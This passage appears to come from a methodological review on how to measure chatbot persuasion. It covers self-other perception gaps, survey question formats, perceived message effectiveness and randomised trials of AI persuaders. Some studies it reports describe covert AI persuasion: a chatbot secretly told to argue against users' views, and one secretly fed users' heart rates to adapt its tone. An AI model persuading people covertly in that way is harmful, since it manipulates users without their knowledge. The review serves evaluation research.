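In all three countries, people who saw more influence on others also tended to want more regulation, but the strength of the link varied. In Switzerland it was weak (β = 0.07). A five-point difference in the presumed effect on others went with only about a third of a point more support for regulating deepfakes. Perceived risks to journalism and the economy predicted support much better (β = 0.27 and 0.25). In the United States, each extra point of presumed effect on others went with 0.31 points more support for regulating AI in campaigns, while each extra point of presumed effect on oneself went with 0.08 points less. In Taiwan, support was strongest among people who thought that campaigns influenced both themselves and others, so people evidently don't have to feel immune to want regulation.

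The best evidence that users think chatbots influence them less than other people comes from the ChatGPT experiment on moral dilemmas. Participants thought ChatGPT's advice had changed other people's judgements more often than their own. The main exception is Fu and Li's survey on AI-generated misinformation, in which respondents saw themselves as just as vulnerable as others.

The gap reverses when the question is about benefits. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, surveyed 1,004 people in the United States about ChatGPT. Respondents expected to benefit more than other people from its positive influence, and thought they were better than others at using it critically, ethically and efficiently. The size of this perceived advantage depended on how much they felt they knew about ChatGPT, not on how much they actually knew.

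People who saw themselves as much abler ChatGPT users than others were less supportive of government regulation of it, even though regulation might protect the users they considered less able. A large perceived gap in ability can come from a high opinion of oneself as well as a low opinion of others, and a confident user may see regulation mainly as a nuisance. The same people were more supportive of programmes that teach others to use ChatGPT well, which makes sense if they think the problem is other people's lack of skill.

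Developers might share this preference for educating users over restricting the product, but that would be hard to test because they also have a commercial reason for it.

### Why people claim the benefits and deny the harm

A wish to look good could explain both patterns, since benefiting from a tool is flattering and falling for a fake is not. But a belief in one's own skill would be enough to produce them too. Suppose a user thinks that they handle ChatGPT well 80% of the time and that other people do so 50% of the time. Suppose also that people benefit when they handle it well and that it misleads them when they don't:

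| | Self | Others | Self-other gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 80% | 50% | −30 points |
| Is misled | 20% | 50% | +30 points |

Users' belief in their own skill leads them to expect more benefit from AI than other people get (a first-person effect) and less harm (a third-person effect). They may even be right. Researchers could test whether the first-person effect comes from this belief or from vanity by asking about a benefit that takes no skill, such as automatic subtitles. If people still expected to gain more than others, their belief in their own skill could not be the reason. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI.

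Research on how people share credit with ChatGPT suggests a possible source of their belief in their own skill. Celiktutan, Klesse and Tuk (2024) ran nine studies with 4,498 participants for *Acceptability lies in the eye of the beholder* and found that people thought they contributed more to the work they produced with ChatGPT than other people contributed to theirs. They believed that they used it mostly for inspiration and that others used it to get out of doing the work. They also considered their own use more acceptable than other people's.

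Turner's *How Generative AI Alters Our View of Work* reports that, on average, people credited ChatGPT with 46% of their own work and 62% of other people's. If everyone had used ChatGPT in the same way, these averages could not both be right.

There may have been a real difference, though. By Turner's account, the participants who did the tasks themselves could choose whether to use ChatGPT, while those who judged someone else considered a person who had used it, so some of the first group may have used it less. The researchers also ran a ChatGPT detector to check the estimates. But a detector relies on wording, so it would miss an idea that someone took from ChatGPT and rewrote, which is how ChatGPT would influence a person who uses it "for inspiration".

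These findings fit the introspection illusion. People remember wanting only a few ideas, but they judge other people by the finished text. The same could happen with persuasion. A user who asked a chatbot for information remembers wanting it, and may overlook that the answer also took a side.

If desirability drives the reversal, changing the wording of a question should change the gap, even for the same conversation. Users should say that a chatbot "helped" them think about an issue more than it helped others, but that it "steered" others more than it steered them.

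### What doctors and forensic examiners say about themselves

Doctors, whose decisions affect other people, are a useful comparison because drug companies spend money trying to influence them. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of Principles and Pens*, asked 105 trainee doctors in the United States about gifts and other promotions from drug companies. Of the trainees, 61% said promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected. Like other gaps between how people judge themselves and how they judge others, this one doesn't prove that anyone was wrong.

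An evaluator who receives free access to a model and help from the company's staff is in much the same position as the doctors. The comparison is weaker for persuasion by the model itself. A gift can make a doctor feel obliged to return the favour, but a model mostly gives reasons, and an evaluator may be right to accept a good argument. The doctors also compared themselves with colleagues who had similar training, so they had less reason to think they were different than a developer who compares themselves with the public.

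Forensic examiners resemble evaluators more closely, because both are paid to judge evidence impartially and many know something about bias. Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, surveyed 403 examiners in 21 countries. Of these, 71% saw cognitive bias as a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole, 52% saw it as a concern in their own field, and only 26% thought it influenced their own judgements.

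Some of that decline may be justified. A chemist who reads a result off an instrument has less room for bias than someone who compares bite marks by eye, and can say so without self-deception. Examiners may also be more reluctant than AI evaluators to admit bias, because a defence lawyer could use the admission against them in court. But examiners have the advantage of studying evidence that can't try to persuade them, such as fingerprints, while a model questioned about its own safety can produce arguments for whatever answer it gives.

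Both surveys support the prediction that professionals will see a problem in their profession but think it mostly affects their colleagues. Neither measured how much anything influenced the respondents, so they don't show whether AI evaluators are easy to persuade.

Knowledge may protect evaluators a little from AI persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for UK policies in text conversations. The models changed opinions more than any group of human persuaders, including champion debaters. Their lead over humans was 7.0 percentage points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures show the models' lead over human persuaders rather than their whole effect, and they compare people by knowledge of the issue rather than knowledge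 of AI. Still, expertise will probably not protect evaluators much.

### Forecasting what will persuade other people

Developers and evaluators often have to judge how a model affects other people. They may read two sets of transcripts to decide which version of a model is more persuasive. Introspection is of little use here, and research on political campaigners suggests that professional experience helps less than one would hope.

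Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested 172 messages on 21 political issues in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the researchers took real messages from sources such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. They randomly assigned 23,167 people to see messages on three issues or none, then asked everyone for their opinions to estimate how much each message changed people's views.

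They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict how well the messages worked. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, and 91% said they were directly involved in developing messages. Both groups did barely better than chance. Highly experienced practitioners and people who called themselves experts on an issue did no better, and differences in the information available to practitioners didn't explain why some were more accurate than others.

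The public also overestimated the messages' effects, but Douglas and Sutton's students were roughly right about how much others' views had changed. This may be because the students judged classmates reading one text, while these forecasters judged the public's response to messages on many issues.

Practitioners had more realistic expectations about the average effect, but once the researchers allowed for this, practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Predicting the size of an effect is different from predicting which message works best. Suppose message A moves opinion by 1 point and message B by 3 points, and two people make these forecasts:

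| | Message A | Message B | Average error | Picks the stronger message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect | 1 | 3 | | |
| Practitioner | 3 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Layperson | 11 | 13 | 10 | Yes |

The practitioner estimates the size of the effect much more accurately but still picks the wrong message as the more persuasive one. Someone can be good at one of these judgments and bad at the other. An evaluator deciding whether a model's influence is large enough to matter needs to estimate its size, while a developer choosing between two versions needs to know which one persuades more.

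Experts did somewhat better in a study of messages that encouraged Americans to wear masks. *Politicizing mask-wearing* compared forecasts by 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople for seven messages. The forecasts correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople. But all three groups overestimated the effects, partly because the messages did little to persuade Democrats. The experts may again have been more accurate because they expected smaller effects, not because they knew which message was best.

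Skill at persuading people may not help someone forecast persuasion. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, elite debaters were clearly more skilled than randomly chosen laypeople, moving opinions by 8.3 points compared with 4.7. But a debater can adjust to the other person's replies, while a forecaster has to guess how strangers will respond. A company that recruits skilled persuaders to review transcripts may therefore be hiring for the wrong ability.

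The campaign results may understate how well people can predict AI's persuasiveness. Short messages on the same side of an issue often have similar effects, so their ranking is hard to predict and partly due to chance in any experiment. Two versions of a model can differ much more. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited their AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, it lost its entire lead of about 4 points over debaters who had trained against it, a result that an experienced evaluator might have predicted.

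Counting fact-checkable claims might also predict persuasion better than an expert's impression does. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Because this relationship is between group averages, it may not predict the effect of a single conversation well. It also may not hold outside policy debates.

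People who build a persuasive system can overrate it too. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, researchers instructed a chatbot to argue against users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The researchers, one of whom had also worked on the campaign study, had picked a subject they thought would come up often and had tested the instruction on participants' earlier conversations. They expected nearly every user in that group to encounter the subject at least once.

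After five weeks, the subject had come up with only a third of participants. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to the platform, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the eight weeks. The covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. A forecast of the campaign's effect based on that conversation would have been about ten times too high. This is one case, and the researchers misjudged how often the subject would arise, not their own susceptibility. But it is a reason not to assume that developers always underrate how much their systems persuade.

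### Whether difficult material makes skilled people less confident

There is a plausible argument that AI will shrink the self-other gap. Skilled people think they can spot misleading messages that others miss. If AI-generated text is so fluent that even they struggle to do this, they may realise they are as vulnerable as everyone else. Evaluators would then be the first to stop seeing themselves as exceptions, because they see a lot of difficult material.

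*Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect* comes closest to a test. The researchers showed 497 people in Taiwan false health messages written by GPT-4 or by humans. Participants could barely tell which were which (53% accuracy). They then rated how much mental effort the task had taken and how much such messages would influence them and other people.

Participants who found the task harder reported a smaller self-other gap (β = −.30), as the argument predicts. But the gap was larger among those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI (β = .22) and those who were more confident that they could verify information (β = .24). These coefficients are in standard deviations, so they can be added. Someone one standard deviation above average in self-rated AI knowledge should have a gap about 0.08 standard deviations below average if they also find the task one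 standard deviation harder than average, and 0.52 above average if they find it one standard deviation easier.

This doesn't show that difficulty affects skilled people in particular. For that, the researchers would have needed to test whether difficulty reduces the gap more among skilled people than among others, which means adding a term for the combination:

gap = *a* + *b*₁ × skill + *b*₂ × difficulty + *b*₃ × (skill × difficulty)

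If the argument is right, *b*₃ should be negative. The published analysis describes a pattern like this, but its regressions enter skill and difficulty separately. Participants also rated difficulty themselves, so people who are modest about their abilities may both report more effort and admit more influence, without either causing the other.

A second experiment in the same research, with 378 participants, doesn't fit the argument well. Participants either received a short lesson on how AI works, fact-checking or recognising emotional manipulation, or read unrelated travel content. All three lessons made the task feel easier, which should have widened the gap, but the gap shrank by 0.38 to 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. The lesson on emotional manipulation reduced effort and the gap the most, though the lessons' effects on the gap did not differ reliably. Perhaps learning how manipulation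 works makes people see that it could work on them, even if the task also feels easier.

The argument also depends on people noticing when something is hard to judge, which they may not do when talking to a persuasive chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship (*r* = 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. An evaluator who struggles to tell a real photograph from a fake knows the task is hard, but one who has just read a fluent, well-organised argument full of errors may feel better informed than before.

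## Choosing what to ask participants

People are often wrong about what changed their opinion, but they can still say what their opinion is. So the psychology undermines some kinds of self-report and leaves others mostly intact. Suppose a chatbot has argued that a city should charge drivers to enter the centre. An evaluator could ask its users:

- "Did this conversation influence you?"
- "How persuasive was the chatbot?"
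- "What would you have thought without the conversation?"
- "What do you think of the charge now?"

Users can say what they think now without knowing why they think it, but the other questions all require insight into causes. Users can't say whether the conversation influenced them unless they know where their present opinion came from. Rating the chatbot's persuasiveness requires judging how well its arguments change minds, whether their own or other people's. Saying what they would have thought without the chatbot requires subtracting its influence from their opinion, which participants in the ChatGPT advice experiments did badly.

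To turn users' current views into an estimate of the chatbot's effect, the evaluator needs a comparison group:

effect = average view after the chatbot − average view in the comparison group

The comparison between the groups can be accurate even if people misreport their views. If everyone overstates their support by half a point because the charge sounds public-spirited, both groups' averages rise by half a point and the difference between them stays the same. Errors that vary at random from person to person make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Misreporting biases the result only if it differs between the groups, as it would if the chatbot's users guessed that they were supposed to have changed their minds (a demand effect).

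This method gives only an average, so a difference of 0.3 points doesn't show which users changed their views. Evaluators keep asking the questions about causes because they appear to give an answer for every user and don't need a comparison group.

### Asking people how their views changed

In 2017 the polling firm JMC Analytics surveyed 575 Alabama voters about Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the US Senate who faced allegations of sexual misconduct against underage women. It asked whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him. The results appalled many commentators: 29% said "more likely", and evangelical Christians gave that answer more often than "less likely".

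Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, offer a less shocking explanation, that these voters were saying they supported Moore anyway. Survey researchers call it *response substitution* when people answer a different question from the one they were asked. Here, they use a question about how their attitude changed to say what their attitude is. Graham and Coppock found nearly 200 questions of this type in American polls from 2017 and 2018, and "Did this chatbot change your mind?" is the same type of question.

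To check such answers against a measured effect, they asked about Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican legislator in Minnesota whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. One group read about Cornish and the accusation, then said whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him. In a separate group, only a random half read about the accusation, and everyone used a seven-point scale to rate how likely they were to support him.

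| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Said the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish | 87% | 24% |
| Measured effect on support, in points | +0.02 | −2.01 |

Nearly all the Democrats said the accusation had put them off, but it had no measurable effect on their support. Most Republicans said it had made no difference, but their support fell by two points.

Some of the Democrats may have been right, since someone who would never have voted for Cornish can still think less of him after an accusation. A scale of voting likelihood wouldn't measure that. Also, only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the question about change. But a pollster who believed these answers would have concluded that the accusation reduced Cornish's support mostly among Democrats, when the measured loss was among Republicans.

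Graham and Coppock tested whether response substitution was the cause by letting some participants state their level of support first. Of the Democrats who did so, only 63% then said that the accusation had made them less likely to support Cornish. Across nine topics, stating an opinion first lowered the share of people who reported any change by 10 percentage points.

Response substitution can make people overstate how much a message changed them, whereas in the earlier research they mostly underestimated it. A user who already liked the congestion charge may say that the chatbot made them more supportive, just to register their support, while a user whom it did persuade may not notice. The Cornish question produced both errors, in different groups. An evaluator therefore can't correct self-reported influence with a fixed multiplier, such as doubling it on the assumption that people report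 half of the real effect.

### Asking what people would have thought otherwise

Graham and Coppock propose the *counterfactual format*, which replaces the question about change with two questions about opinion. Participants first say what they think now, then answer the same question while imagining that they did not know the information. The researcher subtracts the second answer from the first, much as Douglas and Sutton did with recalled views.

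When the researcher controls who receives the information, participants who haven't seen it can answer in the opposite order. They give their view, then read the information and answer again as if they had known it. The researcher can check the guesses because each group imagines the situation the other group was in.

The researchers tried both formats on ten pieces of information and analysed Democrats and Republicans separately, which gave 20 comparisons with a measured effect. Estimates from questions about change had the wrong direction in 12 comparisons, while estimates from the counterfactual format had the wrong direction in 3. According to the *Errata*, in two of those three cases neither the counterfactual estimate nor the measured effect was distinguishable from zero.

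Direction is a crude test because, when the true effect is close to zero, chance largely determines whether the measured effect is positive or negative. The size of the errors is more informative. After reading a list of provisions in the 2017 US tax law, 58% of Democrats said it had made them less supportive of the law, and 70% of Republicans said it had made them more supportive. The measured effects were small in both parties and could have been due to chance. Estimates from the counterfactual format were close to these measured effects.

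The counterfactual format did less well with Cornish, where it gave estimates of −0.49 points for Democrats and −1.07 for Republicans, while the measured effects were +0.02 and −2.01. In six of the 20 comparisons, the counterfactual estimate differed from the measured effect by more than chance would explain. Graham and Coppock therefore treat the format as a measure of what people believe about an influence, and still consider comparing treated and untreated groups the best way to measure the influence itself.

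The format is most useful when a comparison group is impossible because everyone already knows the information. In late 2019, Graham and Coppock asked 4,034 Americans how strongly they supported impeaching Donald Trump. They then asked how respondents would have answered if they had not known that Trump withheld military aid from Ukraine while urging its president to investigate the Biden family. Seventy-two percent gave the same answer both times, and the average difference was only 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. A company that has already released an AI feature to all its users also lacks a comparison group.

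SurveyMonkey also compared the formats, asking people about their concern over COVID after a new variant emerged. Of those asked about change, 39% said they had become more concerned, compared with 17% of those given the counterfactual format. The company takes the smaller figure as a sign of greater accuracy, which fits Graham and Coppock's results. But a smaller estimate isn't always more accurate, because people who can't reconstruct their old opinion will report little change in the counterfactual format however much there was.

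This is a particular worry with AI advice. Graham and Coppock's experiments gave people a distinct fact, such as an accusation, which they could at least try to set aside. A long conversation with a chatbot may leave someone with a new way of seeing the issue, and it's much harder for them to imagine what they would think without it.

### What persuasiveness ratings can show

Ratings of how persuasive a message seems are easy to collect. They need no comparison group, and a reviewer can make them from a transcript. Health campaigners have long used such ratings, which they call *perceived message effectiveness*, to choose between advertisements before paying to broadcast them. Their debates over whether this works are the best available guide for anyone considering rating chatbots the same way.

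The case for asking participants to rate a message's effectiveness rests largely on a meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*. Across 40 results, people who rated a message as more effective also tended to hold attitudes closer to the one it promoted, with a correlation of .41 after correction for measurement error. Dillard, Weber and Vail concluded that ratings were valuable for developing campaigns, especially when the actual effect is difficult or impossible to measure.

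But this correlation shows which people are more favourable, while a campaigner choosing an advertisement wants to know which message works better. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, examined that question directly in 2018, using 151 comparisons between two messages that had both ratings and measured effects. The better-rated message was more effective in 58% of them, which he could not distinguish from chance. In the 35 studies where he could rank messages by both rating and effect, the two rankings had an average correlation of −.05.

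O'Keefe later explained how both results can be true. In an invented example, four people read message A and four others read message B. Each person rates the message they read from 1 to 7, and a researcher records how far their attitude moves towards it on a 100-point scale. Attitudes in a comparison group that reads neither message do not change.

| | Rating of A | Change after A | Rating of B | Change after B |
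|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Second reader | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Third reader | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fourth reader | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |

Among the readers of each message, those who gave higher ratings moved more. Across all eight readers, the correlation between rating and change is .67, stronger than in the meta-analysis. Yet message A has the higher rating and moved its readers less. A campaigner who relied on the ratings would broadcast the weaker message. An AI developer who chose the lower-rated of two chatbots, wanting the less manipulative one, would release the one that moves people more.

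The arithmetic behind this uses covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, from which the correlation is calculated. With equal numbers of readers, the covariance for everyone splits into two parts:

overall covariance = average covariance within messages + covariance between the messages' means

In the example, differences between readers of the same message contribute 2.5 and differences between messages contribute −0.5, for a total of 2. The first contribution is large enough to hide that the ratings rank the messages in the wrong order. A strong correlation among individuals therefore doesn't show whether ratings rank messages correctly. Researchers have to compare several messages to find out.

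O'Keefe suggests that ratings partly reflect how ready someone already is to change, which could explain why people who give a message higher ratings change more. For example, a smoker who has set a date for quitting might think an anti-smoking advertisement makes a good case, while a committed smoker thinks it is stupid. If six months later the first has quit and the second hasn't, their ratings will have predicted this, even if the advertisement had no effect on either of them.

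Some evidence supports this idea. In several studies, non-smokers rated anti-smoking messages as more effective than smokers did. People who had already had the HPV vaccine rated messages promoting it higher than unvaccinated people did, although the messages could no longer persuade them to get it. Similarly, a chatbot's highest ratings may come from people who were going to agree with it anyway.

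### The defence of ratings

Some researchers argue that ratings do more than reflect what people already think. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007) reports five studies using fear appeals and public service announcements. The data fit the idea that judging a message effective leads to persuasion better than they fit the reverse. In the first two studies, the researchers collected all the data at one time, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. The fifth, an experiment with 119 people and two announcements, had similar results.

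If that is right, better ratings should make a message somewhat more persuasive. But ratings could still be a poor way to rank messages by persuasiveness, because messages can also persuade in other ways. For example, a dull chatbot that supplies many facts might earn poor ratings and still change minds.

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) defend ratings with newer evidence from a randomised trial of anti-vaping advertisements. Once a week for three weeks, 1,514 American teenagers watched either the advertisements or neutral videos about vaping. The advertisements received higher ratings at the start, and a week after the last viewing the teenagers who had seen them were less open to vaping (2.18 on a four-point scale, against 2.36 for those who had seen the neutral videos). Teenagers who gave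 higher ratings were also less open to vaping throughout.

Carrella and colleagues present this as evidence against the critics, but it doesn't answer O'Keefe's objection. Ratings aren't needed to predict that a campaign advertisement will discourage vaping more than a neutral video about how vapes are made. The useful comparison is between the trial's two sets of advertisements, one about damage to health and one about addiction. The health advertisements got better ratings, and teenagers who saw them ended up slightly less open to vaping than those who saw the addiction advertisements (2.16 against 2.21), but that difference could easily be due to chance. So the trial can't show whether the better-rated set was more effective. Its analysis also didn't adjust for how open each teenager was to vaping beforehand, so readiness to change could explain why individual ratings predicted the outcome.

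The trial suggests that some rating questions are better than others. Answers to questions about the advertisement's effect on the viewer, such as how much it discouraged them from vaping, predicted openness to vaping more strongly (β = −.38) than answers about whether it was convincing, informative or attention-grabbing (β = −.17). But the more predictive questions are closer to "did this influence you?", so they share its problems.

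A better defence of ratings is that O'Keefe's 58% must understate their accuracy. If two messages are about equally effective, chance determines which one does better in an experiment, and no rating could predict that. The figure also has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as about 66%.

Stated attitudes face the same problem of luck, but they do better than ratings. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* (Tappin and Hewitt, 2024) reviews evidence on testing health messages and reports another of O'Keefe's findings. The message that did better on stated attitudes also did better on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82%). Some of that agreement may be luck too. If the same participants supplied both measures, a message that happened to get an easily persuaded group would do well on both. Even so, an evaluator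 who can't measure behaviour has a stronger case for measuring attitudes than for collecting ratings.

Ratings can still reveal that a draft confuses or offends people, and asking for reasons can show why. They may also separate messages that differ enormously, though O'Keefe's pairs of campaign messages often didn't differ that much. But the evidence doesn't support using ratings to choose between two similar versions of a chatbot, and they can't show how many points either version will move anyone.

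### A chatbot that read its users' heart rates

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured both ratings and attitudes with the same chatbot. Their 24 participants wore virtual reality headsets that could measure heart rate and pupil size. Each participant chose four topics on which they had a clear opinion, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argued against their views in four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes.

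In two of the four conversations, the model received the participant's heart rate and pupil measurements, with instructions to infer their state of mind and adapt its tone. Participants did not know this during the first two conversations, one with sensing and one without. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would read these signals, and they had two more conversations, again one of each kind. They rated their agreement with each topic before and after, and the chatbot's persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

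While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot at 3.75 with it and 2.33 without it. Their attitudes also moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position over all four conversations when it had the signals. An evaluator would have reached the right conclusion about the sensing from either measure.

When participants learned about the sensing, ratings fell by an estimated 1.57 points, and the sensing chatbot's advantage shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Attitude movement showed no corresponding change between the two halves of the session. Someone with only the ratings would have concluded that disclosure had made the chatbot much less persuasive.

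Participants may have judged the chatbot more harshly once they knew it was monitoring their bodies, but still been persuaded as much by its arguments. People can also rate a chatbot's arguments well without changing their attitudes. One participant thought the chatbot's points were "quite valid" but said they had not changed their mind, because their opinion was already very strong.

The experiment has serious limits. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or boredom could have lowered the ratings, although the drop was sudden, which makes a gradual effect like these less likely. Participants also discussed a different topic in each conversation, and the topics they chose first may have differed from those they left until last. All 24 participants came through university channels, and the model is several generations old.

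The small sample matters most for the finding that attitudes did not change. The estimated effect of the sensing on attitudes has a margin of error of about half a point. If the comparison between the two halves was about as precise, disclosure could have reduced attitude movement by nearly half a point without anyone detecting it. So the experiment shows that ratings can fall sharply with no detectable change in attitudes, but not that disclosure leaves a chatbot's influence intact.

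Wei and colleagues also had no participants who talked to a chatbot that wasn't trying to persuade them. They could compare the chatbot with and without the sensing, but couldn't tell how much of the overall movement came from its arguments.

### Ratings in research on AI persuasion

Published results on how persuasive AI is sometimes mix ratings with measured changes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders and found no overall difference (*g* = 0.02, where *g* is a version of *d* adjusted for small samples). The newest model in those studies was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so the result describes older systems.

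Hölbling and colleagues used perceived effectiveness as an outcome only when a study had no measure closer to a change in belief or behaviour. Two of the 12 estimates are based on ratings. Both come from a single study of vaccination messages written by GPT-3 and cover 1,245 of the 17,422 participants.

These two estimates probably make little difference to the overall average, but they matter more in comparisons between topics because they are half of the meta-analysis's four health estimates. An apparent difference between health and politics could instead be a difference between rating a message and being persuaded by it. The problem is easy to miss because the meta-analysis groups ratings with measured attitude change and support for policies under "attitude". A cautious reader would repeat the calculation without the two estimates, using the data the researchers published.

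Carrella and colleagues used ratings to measure persuasion in all three of their main experiments on political advertisements matched to the reader's personality. Their 1,767 participants rated matched advertisements as more persuasive than unmatched ones. The scale included statements such as "Overall, I like this ad" and "I would click on this link after seeing the ad". The researchers argue that this makes the scale more trustworthy, because attitudes and intentions are good guides to which message works better. But a voter can like an advertisement without supporting the party or policy it promotes, so these experiments leave open whether the advertisements changed anyone's politics.

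A reviewer can't tell from the word "persuasive" in a study's title or summary whether the researchers measured ratings of the message or stated attitudes on the issue. The reviewer has to find the wording of the question and check whether it mentions the message or only the issue. For example, "How convincing was the chatbot's case for the charge?" measures a rating, while "Do you support the charge?" measures a stated attitude.

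### Which question to use

An evaluator can ask more than one of these questions, but should ask for the current opinion first. People who have already stated their opinion are less likely to use a later question about change to express it. Asking about influence first could also reveal the study's purpose, and people who have just denied being influenced may feel they have to stick to their old opinion.

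The question about participants' current view should be worded the same for everyone, including the comparison group, and shouldn't mention the AI. People in the comparison group can't say how persuasive a chatbot was if they never talked to it, so there would be nothing to compare the other participants' ratings with.

| Question | What it can show | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| "Did this influence you?" | Whether people believe they were influenced. They may report too much influence or too little. | To compare people's beliefs with a measured effect, never in place of one |
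| "How persuasive was it?" | What people think of the message or the system | To improve drafts and find out what puts people off, not to choose between similar versions or estimate the size of an effect |
| "What would you have thought without it?" | How far people believe their view has moved, usually with less bias than a direct question about change | When the AI has already reached everyone, or alongside a comparison group to show how much influence people miss |
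| "What do you think now?" | The average effect on stated attitudes, if the evaluator assigned people at random, but not which individuals changed | As the main question whenever random assignment is possible |

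## Measuring attitude change against a comparison group

A participant who rates a policy at 58 out of 100 after talking to a chatbot may have held the same view beforehand, or may have warmed to the policy for some unrelated reason. A randomised trial allows for both possibilities. It has six steps:

1. Ask all participants for their view of the issue.
2. Assign them at random to the chatbot or to a comparison group. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure.
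3. Hold the conversation, while the comparison group does something else that takes about as long.
4. Ask everyone the same questions again.
5. Subtract the comparison group's average change from the chatbot group's average change.
6. Ask both groups again some weeks later, to see how much of the difference remains.

### A worked estimate

Suppose an evaluator runs this trial with 500 people in each group and gets these invented averages on a 100-point scale:

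| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Comparison | 50 | 52 | +2 |

effect = (58 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 6 points

Without the comparison group, the evaluator would have credited the chatbot with all 8 points, including 2 that might have come from thinking about the issue for longer or from that morning's news.

The estimate also depends on who happened to land in which group. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, then

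standard error = 20 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 1.26

95% interval = 6 ± 1.96 × 1.26, or about 3.5 to 8.5 points

The chatbot almost certainly moves opinion, but the effect could be anywhere from four to eight points. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many people. If attitude changes vary as much as they did here, an evaluator needs about 175 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect, and about 6,300 per group for the same chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two versions of a chatbot.

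Reporting only the share of users who say "it changed my mind" leaves out the size and direction of the change, and whether the chatbot caused it. If 30% of the chatbot group say so, they may have moved by 2 points or by 40, and some may have moved away from the chatbot's position. Some of the comparison group would probably also say that their minds had changed.

The share of people who report a change can also be about right even when many of the individual reports are wrong. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, asked Americans twice about foreign aid, imported medicines or genetically modified organisms, and many of them read a short text in between. Respondents then said whether their view had changed since the first question. About 28% said it had, and about 30% of answers had changed,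 but the two groups only partly overlapped. Among those who reported a change, 47% had given the same answer both times and another 12% had moved in the opposite direction to the one they reported. Respondents correctly reported only 39% of the changes that did occur.

Some of these mismatches aren't mistakes, because a scale with few options can hide a small change, and someone may answer differently the second time out of carelessness. Carelessness mostly cancels out when researchers compare group averages, but not when they count people who say they changed.

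### Trials of 19 AI models

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials of this kind, which came before the contest between AI and champion debaters. Across three experiments, 42,357 people in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times. The researchers told 19 models to argue for political positions drawn from a set of 707.

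Before and after the conversation, participants rated on a 0–100 scale whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" score, so someone who pushed every slider to the right would not get the highest score. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In two of the three experiments, the comparison group talked to GPT-4o about subjects such as cats, office work or iPhones, so both groups chatted with an AI.

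With the smallest model, opinion moved about 1 point more than in the comparison group. Among the commercial models in the third experiment, the effect was 8.6 points for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3, 10.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference between the two GPT-4o versions to *post-training*, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. A routine update can therefore make a model more persuasive, and a trial of last year's version may not accurately predict the effect of this year's.

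Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions to the model raised it by up to 27%. The most effective training method used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's attitude. At each turn, this second model scored at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 for the freely available Llama models, but only about 0.6 points for commercial ones. Tailoring the arguments to the participant added 0.4 points, which only a very large trial could detect.

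The 27% gain came from telling models to rely on facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four newer models and found no overall benefit, and it made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive. An evaluator who wants to know how persuasive a model could be therefore has to try several instructions on that model.

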